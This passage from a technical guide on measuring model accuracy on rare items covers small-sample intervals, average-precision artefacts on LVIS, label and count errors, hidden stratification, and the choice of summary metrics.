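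Retrieval can almost close the gap when the searched collection is certain to contain the answer. *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about people's lives. In one configuration, accuracy on simple factual questions was 73.2% for the least-known people and 89.5% for the best-known without retrieval, and about 98% for both groups with it. But the questions came from the same database that the system searched, which is the best case for retrieval.

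*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with web search on, by asking for the bibliographic details of 931 scientific papers. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, such as the year or the journal, but only 50.9% of the records were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which had few or no citations, than for highly cited older papers.

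Those papers were new as well as obscure, so frequency doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-5's accuracy was 59.7% on AI papers published in 2025 and 34.6% on those published in 2026, although both groups appeared after its stated knowledge cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch think that search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers properly. When they had the models revise their records against entries from a publishers' database, the share of fully correct records rose to 78.3%, so ordinary web search had often failed to get existing information into the answer.

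A breakdown by frequency for a model without tools may therefore poorly describe the product people use. The product may reason before it answers and search the web, which can shrink the accuracy gap between common and rare facts. It may also do badly on subjects its search engine covers poorly, however often they appeared in the training data. Evaluators who want to know how a product handles rare facts should test it with the reasoning settings and search tools its users have, and record whether the search found a page with the answer.

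## Measurement errors that affect rare buckets most

A low score on rare items can come from the test instead of the model. Rare buckets have few test cases, average precision behaves differently when a category is scarce, and a few wrong counts or labels can affect a large share of a small bucket. Some of these errors lower the rare-bucket score and others raise it, so the measured gap between rare and common items may be too large or too small.

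### Too few test cases

Suppose a model gets 3 of 5 test cases right in a rare category. Its measured accuracy is 60%, but a model with a true accuracy of 30% would get the same result 13% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 85% would get it 14% of the time. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an accuracy of p on n cases, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

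with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 of 5, the interval runs from about 23% to 88%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on samples this small. It would run from 17% to 103%, and for a model with 5 of 5 correct it would have no width at all. The Wilson interval for 5 of 5 runs from 57% to 100%.

Pooling rare categories into a bucket helps, but less than the number of cases suggests. If 300 categories have 5 cases each, the bucket has 1,500 cases, and at 60% accuracy the margin would be about ±2.5 points if the cases were independent. They usually aren't, because a model that recognises one picture of a night snake will probably recognise others. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the pooled score:

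design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per category and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same category. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 1,500 cases then contain as much information as 500 independent ones, and the margin grows to ±4.3 points.

Adding pictures of the same categories would hardly reduce the uncertainty, but adding categories would reduce it much more. With 50 cases per category, the bucket would have 15,000 cases, but the design effect would be 25.5, leaving about 588 effective cases.

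This calculation treats the 300 categories as a sample of rare categories in general. An evaluator who cares only about these 300 can ignore the variation from which categories were sampled, and the margin is then about ±1.8 points. Evaluators should say whether their interval is for rare categories in general or only for those in the test.

Resampling by category gives an interval without requiring an estimate of ρ. The evaluator draws 300 categories at random from the 300, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a category is drawn, the evaluator includes all its test cases. The evaluator then computes the bucket's score, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Resampling individual cases instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

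Gupta and colleagues used this method to compare two detectors on the LVIS test set, one based on ResNet-101 and the other on the larger ResNeXt-101. The detectors had an overall AP of 20.0 and 20.5, respectively. Resampling the per-category differences in AP gave an interval of 0.002 to 1.015 for the average difference. A permutation test, which checks how often a difference this large would arise if the two detectors' scores were swapped at random, gave a p-value of 0.049, so half a point of overall AP was just enough to tell the detectors apart.

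Rare AP averages over fewer categories than overall AP, so models must differ by more on it before their ranking is reliable. The ResNet-101 detector led on rare AP in the validation set (15.8 to 15.6) but trailed in the test set (9.4 to 9.8). Gupta and colleagues note that their models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is true of overall AP but not of rare AP.

A bigger random sample may still contain too few rare items. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports on checks of 12,464 observations whose identifications the wildlife site's users had agreed on. The sample was large enough for confident estimates of accuracy in many common groups, but too small in every group of species with fewer than 100 observations. The site's staff concluded that they would probably have to sample rare species on purpose. Evaluators can do the same, as long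 as they weight the cases back to their natural shares when they compute overall accuracy.

### How average precision changes with the test set

Precision depends on how common a category is in the test, even if the model's ability stays the same. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) contrasts it with the true-positive rate (the share of real cases that a model flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of other cases that it flags), which don't depend on this. If π is the share of test cases that belong to the category, then

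precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A model that flags 80% of real cases and 1% of the others has a precision of 90% when π is 10%, but only 7% when π is 0.1%. AP also depends on π, as with the chest X-rays. To compare ability across buckets, an evaluator can therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

Gupta and colleagues found that AP also depends on the number of test images. They ran one fixed detector on random subsets of the LVIS test set and averaged the results over 30 subsets of each size.

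| Test images | Rare AP | Common AP | Frequent AP | Overall AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 11.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 24.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 29.2 | 22.1 |
| 15,000 | 10.0 | 21.7 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| 20,000 (all) | 8.8 | 18.7 | 27.2 | 18.4 |

The detector was the same in every row, but its rare AP fell by 23% between the smallest subset and the full set, while frequent AP fell by 10%. The middle bucket lost the most, 27%, so the problem extends beyond the categories LVIS calls rare. Rare AP was also the least stable, with a standard deviation of 1.71 across subsets of 5,000 images, compared with 0.28 for frequent AP.

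To check that object detection wasn't the cause, Gupta and colleagues simulated a simple classifier. Each test case belonged to the category with a fixed probability, between 0.001 and 0.1. Scores came from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for cases in the category and −1 for the others. These distributions never changed, so the classifier's ability stayed constant. At every frequency, average AP fell as the test set grew, then levelled off. A second simulation, with scores modelled on those of a real classifier, gave the same pattern.

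A small test set can give a higher average AP than a large one because a lucky ranking raises AP by more than an unlucky one lowers it. Suppose a test set contains one toaster, and on average one false detection has a higher confidence than the correct one. AP is 1 if no false detection ranks above the correct one, 1/2 if one does, and 1/3 if two do. If the number of higher-ranked false detections follows a Poisson distribution with mean one, the average AP is 0.63. Now suppose the test set is very large, every toaster is detected with the same confidence, and there are as many false detections above that confidence as there are toasters. Half of the detections at or above that confidence are wrong, so AP is 0.5.

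The mix of categories also changes with the size of the evaluation set, because a smaller set may contain no examples of a rare category. In LVIS, rare categories made up 15.1% of the categories in the 5,000-image validation set and 28.2% of those in the 20,000-image test set. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this change alone could lower overall AP by about 2 points. The ResNet-101 detector lost 6 points between validation and test, so most of its drop came from lower scores within the frequency buckets.

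An evaluator can still fairly compare two models on the same images, but not one model's validation score with another's test score, or rare AP from two benchmarks of different sizes. Gupta and colleagues suggested enlarging the validation set, and later releases of LVIS have 20,000 images in each of the validation and test sets. To compare sets of different sizes, an evaluator can draw random subsets of the larger set that match the smaller one in size, as in the experiment above.

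### Limits on the number of detections

Benchmarks usually cap how many detections a model can submit for each image, to keep files small. LVIS allows only the 300 most confident, but it has over a thousand categories, so a detector can't submit even one guess for each category. In *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) raised the cap for one trained detector and scored it again.

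| Detections allowed per image | Rare AP | Frequent AP | Overall AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.5 | 26.1 | 18.2 |
| 300 (standard) | 12.6 | 28.6 | 22.6 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 29.7 | 25.0 |
| 5,000 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| 10,000 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 26.1 |

Raising the cap from 300 to 5,000 detections increased rare AP by more than half, but frequent AP by only 1.4 points. The detector had found many of the rare objects, but its more confident detections of common objects filled the 300 places. When Dave and colleagues kept only the detector's output for rare categories, rare AP was 18.5 even with the standard cap. On COCO, which has 80 categories, raising the cap made almost no difference.

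The cap also makes it possible to raise the score by discarding good detections. Dave and colleagues give an example in which a detector may submit only two detections for an image. It has two detections of class A, each with confidence 1.0, and one of class B with confidence 0.8. They assume these confidences are accurate, so both A detections are right and the B detection is right 80% of the time.

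If the detector submits its two most confident detections, it finds everything in class A and nothing in class B, so AP is 1.0 for A and 0 for B, an average of 0.5. If it instead submits one detection from A and the one from B, AP for A falls to 0.5 because it finds only half of the objects, but expected AP for B rises to 0.8, and the expected average is 0.65. The detector scores higher by replacing a detection that is certainly right with one that may be wrong, because the two classes count equally and B's AP was 0. Without the cap, it could submit all three detections, and their order across classes wouldn't matter.

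The same trick raises scores on LVIS without changing the detector. Dave and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most confident detections of each category across the whole validation set, then applied the usual cap of 300 per image. This removed many confident detections of common objects and made room for less confident ones of rare objects. Rare AP rose from 12.6 to 15.5 and overall AP by 1.2 points, about as much as a typical published method gains.

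Dave and colleagues recommend replacing the standard score with AP-Fixed, which removes the limit on detections per image and instead allows 10,000 detections per category across the whole test set, so detections in one category no longer displace those in another. When they used it to re-evaluate common techniques for skewed data, several gains in overall AP shrank or disappeared.

| Change to the detector | Gain with the standard cap | Gain under AP-Fixed |
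| --- | --- | --- |
| Federated loss | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| BaGS loss | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| Last layer retrained with categories drawn equally | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Categories drawn equally throughout training | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Repeat factor sampling | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Larger network (ResNeXt-101) | +3.9 | +3.2 |

The two losses are training objectives designed to penalise rare categories less. They mostly raised the confidence of rare detections, so more of them fit under the cap. With BaGS, rare AP under AP-Fixed was a point lower than with ordinary training. Repeat factor sampling kept most of its gain, so Gupta and colleagues' improvement from it was probably real. The result for retraining the last layer doesn't undermine the earlier gains on ImageNet-LT, because a classifier there gives one answer per image and there is no cap.

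AP-Fixed doesn't measure whether a confidence score means the same thing in different categories, which matters to anyone who displays every detection above a single threshold, such as 0.5. Dave and colleagues propose AP-Pool as an additional diagnostic metric. It ranks the detections of all categories in one list and computes a single AP. Each object counts equally, so frequent categories dominate the result and can hide changes in rare ones. For this reason, they also report AP-Pool by frequency bucket. When they recalibrated a detector's confidence for each category on the training data, overall AP-Pool rose from 27.8 to 29.5, but AP-Pool for rare categories fell from 16.1 to 12.8.

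LVIS annotators checked each category on only some of the images, and the scoring ignores detections of a category on the rest. *TIDE* (2020), a tool that sorts a detector's errors by type, originally left out these ignored detections too, so when a detector found an object but gave it the wrong name, the tool often recorded the object as missed. A corrected version reclassified most of these misses as naming errors, which reversed the conclusion about what detectors get wrong on LVIS.

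### Counts that put items in the wrong bucket

Wrong frequency counts can make a breakdown misleading even when every answer is scored correctly. In the hand check by Kandpal and colleagues, about 60% of the documents they had counted as relevant contained at least some relevant information. If the figure were 60% for every question, all counts would be too high by the same factor, which would shift the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. But some questions would fall on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. With a cut at 10, for example, a question with 15 counted documents would really have 9 and would belong below the cut.

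Errors that vary between items do more damage than errors that affect all items equally, and false matches inflate small counts by the largest proportion. Suppose an image tagger wrongly reports each concept in one of every 100,000 pictures that lack it. Across 400 million pictures, that makes about 4,000 false matches per concept. The count for a concept with a million real pictures barely changes, but a concept with 100 appears to have about 4,100, and so does nearly every other very rare concept.

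An evaluator who has checked the tagger on common concepts may not notice this. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect in finance, using official records to tell which detections were real. Their program detected economic announcements from sudden moves in share-index futures. When every date had an announcement, none of its detections were false. When 82% of dates had one, 9% of detections were false, and when about 10% did, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision on the first two sets of dates would predict 95.5% for the third, but it was 18.3%. The precision formula above, with the program's error rates, predicted 17.7%.

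Misplaced items also distort a small bucket more than a large one. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about common facts, of which a model gets 60% right, and 100 about rare facts, of which it gets 20% right. If counting errors put 5% of each group in the other bucket, the rare bucket will hold 95 rare questions and 50 common ones, and its score will rise to 33.8%. The common bucket will hold 950 common questions and 5 rare ones, and its score will fall only to 59.8%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 26, almost entirely because the rare bucket's score changed.

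Random errors flatten a fitted trend in a similar way. If the errors in the logarithm of the count are unrelated to its true value, then

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true base-10 logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have one of 0.5, which means that counts are typically wrong by a factor of about three. V is then 1 and E is 0.25, so an accuracy gain of 10 points per tenfold increase would look like 8.

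Missed synonyms can have the opposite effect. If an evaluator counts only the name "cash machine" and uses that name in the test, a common object will look rare and may also score badly, which makes the trend look steeper than it is.

Dropping items with a count of zero removes some rare items more often than others. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of finding each relevant document. It will miss a fact's only document 40% of the time, both documents of a two-document fact 16% of the time, and all five documents of a five-document fact 1% of the time. Many of the rarest facts would drop out of the test, and those that remained would tend to be facts whose documents use names the search recognises. Those facts may also be easier for a model. Kandpal and colleagues can't tell from their hand check how often this happened, because they read only documents the search had found.

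The most useful check is to count in more than one way. Udandarao and colleagues repeated their analysis with counts from captions alone and from pictures alone, and performance still rose with the logarithm of the count. An evaluator can also read a sample of matches from each frequency bucket, search by hand for some items with a count of zero, and recompute the scores without items near a bucket boundary.

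### Wrong labels in small categories

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. The same number of errors distorts measured accuracy more in a smaller category. If 5 pictures of other things are wrongly included in a category with 1,000 correctly labeled pictures, a perfect model will score 99.5% on it, but if the category has only 5 correctly labeled pictures, the model will score 50%.

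The number of errors can differ between categories, but a rare category has many more outside cases that could be mislabelled into it than real ones. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for medical scans in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had a disease, and the program that supplied the test labels correctly labelled all of them but also labelled 10% of healthy patients as having it. Of the resulting 1,900 positive labels, 900 were wrong. A perfect diagnostic model matched only the 1,000 correct ones, so its measured recall was 53%. With the same labelling error rates, measured recall would be 81% if 30% of patients had the disease and 9% if 1% had it.

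When a category is rare enough, even a very accurate labeller's flags are often wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers violating content that makes up 0.1% of what a platform's users see. If a language model wrongly flags just 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the items it flags will be acceptable.

Human labellers have the same difficulty in practice. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, studied photographs from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park. An average of 27 volunteers looked at each photograph, and the species with the most votes became its label. These labels matched experts' answers on 97.9% of a random sample. The label "giraffe" was always right, but "jackal" was right 70% of the time and "aardwolf"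 50%. If a benchmark used these labels uncorrected, a perfect model would be marked wrong on half of the photographs labelled "aardwolf".

Rarity explains only some of the volunteers' errors. Volunteers also confused species of similar size, shape and colour, and they labelled some species perfectly, even rare ones. Among the other species, the rarer the animal, the more often volunteers reported it when it was absent and missed it when it was present.

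Missing labels also affect object detection scores, because a detector that finds an unlabelled object gets a false positive. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people annotate the COCO validation images again for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, and the number of labelled objects rose by 40%. Scores changed, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same on COCO and three other datasets. This result is reassuring for benchmarks with a few dozen common categories, but it is weaker evidence for a rare bucket, where a few objects can decide the order of two models.

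Li, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels*, trained detectors on a version of LVIS with incorrect labels and found that the errors hampered the learning of rare categories. Such a detector's low score on the rare bucket is accurate, but bad training labels are partly responsible for it, and adding more examples labelled just as badly might not help much.

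Automatic label cleaning is risky for rare categories. A common method treats an example as mislabelled if a network's prediction disagrees strongly with its label. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) found that this works poorly on skewed data, because networks learn the common categories first and mistake correctly labelled rare examples for common ones. Cleaning a test set this way could remove the rare examples that the model gets wrong, which would raise its score.

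Expert checking is safer but expensive, and small expert-checked sets bring back the problem of sample size. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) describes a set of 406 chest X-ray reports that six annotators checked by hand for 26 findings. A finding that occurs in 1% of reports would appear in about four of them. Swanson and colleagues dealt with this by sending experts extra pictures that volunteers had labelled as rare species. They also found that disagreement among volunteers was a good sign of a wrong label, so experts can start with the disputed pictures. Checking extra pictures labelled as rare will find false aardwolves but not the real ones that volunteers called something else, so experts also need to check a random sample of the other pictures.

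Dong and colleagues also deliberately added rare findings to one of their chest X-ray test sets. They reported the radiologists' agreement as plain counts, because statistics that correct for chance agreement can be unstable when a finding is rare. Suppose two radiologists read 100 X-rays and each marks two as showing a rare finding, but only one X-ray is marked by both. They agree on 98 of the 100, and Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected statistic, is 0.49. If each had marked only one X-ray, and not the same one, they would still agree on 98, but kappa would be about −0.01.

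### What to state with a rare-bucket score

Readers can interpret a score on rare items only if the evaluator states:

- what the item is, where its counts come from, and which names or synonyms they include
- where the bucket boundaries lie, and how many items and test cases each bucket holds
- how many items the evaluator dropped, including those with a count of zero, and why
- a confidence interval for each bucket, and whether it allows for correlation within categories
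- the exact metric, the size of the test set, how common the rare categories are in it, and any cap on the model's output
- the error rates that a hand check found in the counts and labels of the rare bucket itself

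## When an overall average hides rare failures, and when it does not

How much an average hides depends on the rare items' share of the test and on how much worse the model does on them. Because overall accuracy is a weighted sum of bucket scores, it falls below accuracy on the common items by

rare items' share of test cases × (accuracy on common items − accuracy on rare items)

If rare items make up 4% of the test and the model does 50 points worse on them, the average drops by only 2 points. If they make up 97% of the test, the average is mostly a score for rare items.

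### Rare items with a small share of the test

In *GUITAR*, Zhang and colleagues found that the least visited quarter of screen states accounted for 3.7% of the steps in Maps, 6.1% in the recipe app Kitchen Stories and 2.7% on the travel site Booking. A software agent that failed all of these steps would lose only about 4 percentage points, averaged across the three.

The agents did not consistently do worst in rare states, though, and success neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of visits. The published shares match 7 of 192 steps in Maps, 7 of 115 in Kitchen Stories and 2 of 73 on Booking (or multiples of these counts), which are too few for a reliable success rate.

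The gap is much clearer in medicine. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of patients' symptoms and asked for the five most likely diseases. They grouped the patients by how common the disease is in the population, which is not the same as how often it appears in training data. Eight small open-weight models put the right disease first for about 40% of patients whose disease affects at least 1 in 100,000 people. For patients with rarer diseases, the best of the eight did so 4.6% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model, got 18.6% of these patients right, and 22.4% when it reasoned before answering.

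The full set of patient records has 4,780 patients in the rarer group and 1,167 in the other. A model that scored 4.6% on the rarer group and 40% on the other would average about 11.5% overall. That average is two and a half times the model's accuracy on the rarer group, even though four-fifths of the patients are in that group, because two-thirds of the correct answers come from the other group.

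This difference can change a decision. Suppose a hospital wants to rely on the model's first suggestion only for the tenth of patients where the model is most confident, and wants at least half of those suggestions to be right. If the model is right for a fraction p of all patients and the hospital relies on it for a fraction c, then

highest possible accuracy on the chosen patients = p / c (or 100%, if p is larger than c)

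For the rarer diseases, even a perfect measure of confidence would fall short of the target, because the limit is 4.6 / 10, or 46%. The average of 11.5% hides this by making the target look reachable.

The size of the gap also depends on how one averages within each group. These figures count every patient equally. When Jiang and colleagues counted every disease equally, models still did better on the less rare diseases, but only by a factor of about two to six. A few diseases with many patient records probably explain much of the difference.

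### Groups that the labels do not name

A breakdown by frequency can also hide failures if the rare cases share a label with common ones. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised groups within a category that can affect how well a model works.

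Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist looked through the errors of a chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then compared the two groups using AUC, the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. (The three figures don't combine exactly. If all of them used the same X-rays of healthy lungs, the overall AUC would be 0.91.)

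About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the model could score well partly by recognising the treatment. It was worst at finding patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Sorting findings by frequency would not have revealed this, because these X-rays all have the label "pneumothorax" and fall in the same bucket. The same problem arises when an evaluator counts an unusual photograph of a bicycle with all the other bicycles.

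Labelling subgroups and sorting them by frequency only sometimes helps to find failures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but 91.1% of cervical fractures (13% of the total) and 90.0% of subtle fractures (6%). These percentages imply that about 7 of the 12 fractures the model missed were cervical. But the model detected 95.7% of the rarest type by location (29 cases), a higher rate than for cervical fractures (81 cases).

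In MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, the most common of the three labelled kinds of abnormality had the lowest AUC. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.76, while metal hardware appeared in only 11% and had an AUC of 0.98. Hardware is easy to see, whereas joint disease can be subtle, and the dataset's original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal.

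Evaluators can look for hidden groups by having specialists list them in advance, by inspecting errors, or by clustering the test images automatically. Clustering worked for the collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the cluster with few errors and 17% of the cluster with many. Clustering did not usefully separate the groups in MURA.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) clustered chest X-rays by their visual features and the predictions of a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model was less than 60% accurate in some groups, but around 90% accurate in most. Breaking the results down by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about patients.

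The clustering may have produced some of these low scores. In photographs of skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was 5% accurate. The model must have classified nearly all of them as malignant. Since the clustering uses the model's predictions, it can gather false alarms into one group, and that group will have low accuracy whether or not its lesions have anything else in common. The group made up about 1% of the test set, so these errors lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

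*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for test sets that identify the relevant subgroups, and describes subgroup results as an important requirement for US Food and Drug Administration approval of medical products.

### Tests where the average already describes the tail

Christoph and colleagues reported both overall accuracy and their rare-weighted score for the eight small models they trained on Wikipedia. The two scores rank the models in nearly the same order, so the average hid little about how these models compare on rare facts.

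| Model | Overall accuracy (rank) | Rare-weighted score (rank) | Rank on facts with 1,024 or more occurrences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, medium | 34.4% (1) | 27.9% (1) | 3 |
| Mamba-2, medium | 32.1% (2) | 26.2% (2) | 7 |
| Llama, small | 31.0% (3) | 24.1% (4) | 1 |
| xLSTM, medium | 30.7% (4) | 24.2% (3) | 5 (tied) |
| GPT-2, medium | 30.4% (5) | 24.0% (5) | 2 |
| Mamba-2, small | 28.6% (6) | 22.9% (6) | 5 (tied) |
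| xLSTM, small | 28.1% (7) | 21.7% (8) | 8 |
| GPT-2, small | 28.0% (8) | 21.8% (7) | 4 |

Only two pairs of neighbours change places, and in both pairs the weighted scores differ by 0.1 points. The reason is the make-up of the test. From the overall accuracy and the accuracies on either side of the cutoff at 1,024 occurrences, one can work out the share of frequent facts:

share of frequent facts = (overall − less frequent) / (frequent − less frequent)

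For the medium Llama model, the share of more frequent facts is (34.4 − 32.7) / (85.4 − 32.7), or 3.2%. For the other seven models, it is between 3.0% and 3.3%. The average therefore mostly measured accuracy on less frequent facts.

In this test, the average hides differences between models on *frequent* facts. The medium Mamba-2 model ranks second overall but seventh on those facts. Even the largest difference between models on frequent facts changes overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

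Overall accuracy and the weighted score can rank models similarly even when the two scores differ. The medium Llama model's overall accuracy is 6.5 points above its weighted score, so the average still overstates how well it does on the rarest facts. On a larger version of the test, where the frequent share is about 1.3% by the same calculation, no model's two scores differ by more than 0.3 points. Christoph and colleagues note that overall accuracy may sometimes be enough to tell which models learn efficiently.

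An average also hides little when the gap between frequent and rare items is small. In *BCL*, F1 scores for frequent and rare entities were generally within 1 or 2 points of each other, and rare entities sometimes scored higher. But a small gap between frequency buckets can still hide larger differences within them, as it did in White and Arase's grammar tests.

### Failure rates and numbers of failures

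A category with a high failure rate can still have fewer failures than one with a low rate. In *DRAGON*, Balla, Zacchiroli and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assign topics such as "database" or "game" to software projects. Their dataset has 239 topics and about 825,000 projects, a tenth of which they set aside for testing. The measure here is recall@5, the share of a topic's projects for which the model's five best guesses include that topic.

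| Topic | Test projects | Recall@5 | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game | 5,085 | 96.1% | 199 |
| Web application | 1,763 | 77.8% | 391 |
| Machine learning | 319 | 43.3% | 181 |
| Social network | 13 | 0% | 13 |

"Game" caused 15 times as many misses as "social network", although the model found nearly every game and not one social network.

The 30 topics with the most misses accounted for 7,139 of the 17,695 misses, or 40.3%, largely because most of these topics are common. They also accounted for about 37,800 of the about 98,800 topic labels in the test projects, or 38%. The model did only slightly worse on them than on the other topics, missing 18.9% of their labels compared with 17.3% of the rest.

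The model failed most often on rare topics. Among topics with about six test projects each, its first guess was right 3.4% of the time on average, and one of its top five guesses was right 13.3% of the time. Since Balla and colleagues split the data at random, six test projects correspond to roughly 50 training projects. Fifty topics of this size would have about 300 test labels in total, or 0.3% of all test labels, so even getting every one wrong would barely change the overall result.

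The *GUITAR* result that 20% of states account for 60.4% of failures is also based on failure counts, so it doesn't show that failure rates are highest in rare states. Zhang and colleagues ranked states by the number of failures in each. A state can rank high because agents fail on a large share of visits or because they visit it often. The most visited quarter of states took up about 52% of steps, so failures would be heavily concentrated even if agents failed at the same rate in every state. Ranking states by failures also guarantees that the top 20% hold at least 20% of failures.

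Breaking results down by state can show where a fix might help. Zhang and colleagues gave agents extra guidance in states with a high failure rate. Success in those states rose from 18.0% to 36.1% on average, but overall success rose by only 2.8 points, or 1.9 points when they chose the states using separate recordings. Giving guidance in every state lowered overall success by 3.2 points.

Counting failures is useful for removing as many errors as possible, but judging whether the model works for a particular topic, disease or screen requires the failure rate.

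### For and against the overall average

Overall accuracy is a good estimate of how often a model will be right if people use it on the same mix of cases as in the test. If every error is also equally harmful, the model with the highest overall accuracy will do the least harm. The average uses every test case, so it usually has a narrower margin of error than a score for a bucket of rare items. It also gives developers no reason to give up thousands of correct answers to gain a handful on unusual cases.

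Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that accuracy treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, and assumes that patients in use resemble those in the test. These assumptions often fail. For example, a model may move from a specialist clinic, where a disease is common, to general screening, where it is rare. For the same reason, Flores and colleagues warn that comparing accuracies from two samples is generally not meaningful when the disease is more common in one of them.

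An overall average can also hide how errors are distributed among users. An accuracy of 90% could mean that everyone gets one wrong answer in ten, or that one person in ten gets only wrong answers and everyone else gets only right ones. Users who need rare items need them repeatedly, as a patient with a rare disease does at every appointment. Badhe and colleagues cite a test of everyday cultural knowledge on which language models did well on questions about the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. They add that people often ask about obscure subjects because they don't know the answer, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice.

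Rarity alone doesn't make an error serious, though, since plenty of rare findings are harmless.

### Choosing a summary score

In a variant of the invented example with 1,000 categories, the head, middle and tail contain 80%, 15% and 5% of the test cases. Model A scores 95%, 85% and 20% on the three buckets, and model B scores 92%, 85% and 60%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | What the summary assumes |
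| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 89.75% | 89.35% | Use matches the test, and all errors cost the same |
| Category-balanced accuracy | 26.6% | 62.6% | Every category matters equally |
| Worst-bucket accuracy | 20% | 60% | Only the weakest bucket matters |
| Cost per 100 cases, if a tail error costs 5 and any other costs 1 | 26.25 | 18.65 | The costs are right, and use matches the test |

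Only overall accuracy favours model A, and it takes little to reverse that. If the tail's share rises from 5% to 6% at the expense of the head, model B comes out slightly ahead. A small difference in cost has the same effect:

expected cost = sum over buckets of (share of cases × error rate × cost of an error)

If an error in the tail is k times as bad as any other, the weighted error total per 100 cases is 6.25 + 4k for model A and 8.65 + 2k for model B. Model B is better whenever k is above 1.2. An evaluator often can't say whether a rare error is 5 or 50 times as bad, but may be confident that it is more than 1.2 times as bad, which is enough to choose between these models.

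Category-balanced accuracy may look like a way to avoid choosing costs, but it has costs built in. For tests with two categories, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) shows that maximising accuracy on rebalanced data minimises the total cost only under one condition. Rearranged, the condition is

cost of a missed positive / cost of a false alarm = number of negatives / number of positives

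If 1% of patients have a disease, the balanced score treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That weight may be about right for an aggressive cancer but far too high for a mild rash. In the invented example, a head category has 1,440 times as many test cases as a tail category, so category-balanced accuracy weights each tail error 1,440 times as heavily as each head error.

Readers can more easily dispute the weight given to each kind of error when it is stated. For yes-or-no diagnoses, Flores and colleagues describe a form of *net benefit* that gives each correct positive a weight of 1 and each correct negative a weight of c / (1 − c), where c is the risk at which a doctor would act. If a doctor would treat a patient at a 10% risk of disease, correctly clearing a healthy patient counts one-ninth as much as finding a sick one.

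The worst-bucket score can reveal failures in small groups that an average could hide, but it depends heavily on how the evaluator divides the test cases into buckets, and chance tends to lower it. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of five buckets, and each bucket has 25 test cases. The lowest of the five measured scores will be about 71% on average, even though the model has no weak bucket. Two models also get the same score if they do equally badly in their worst bucket, even if their accuracy differs greatly in all the others.

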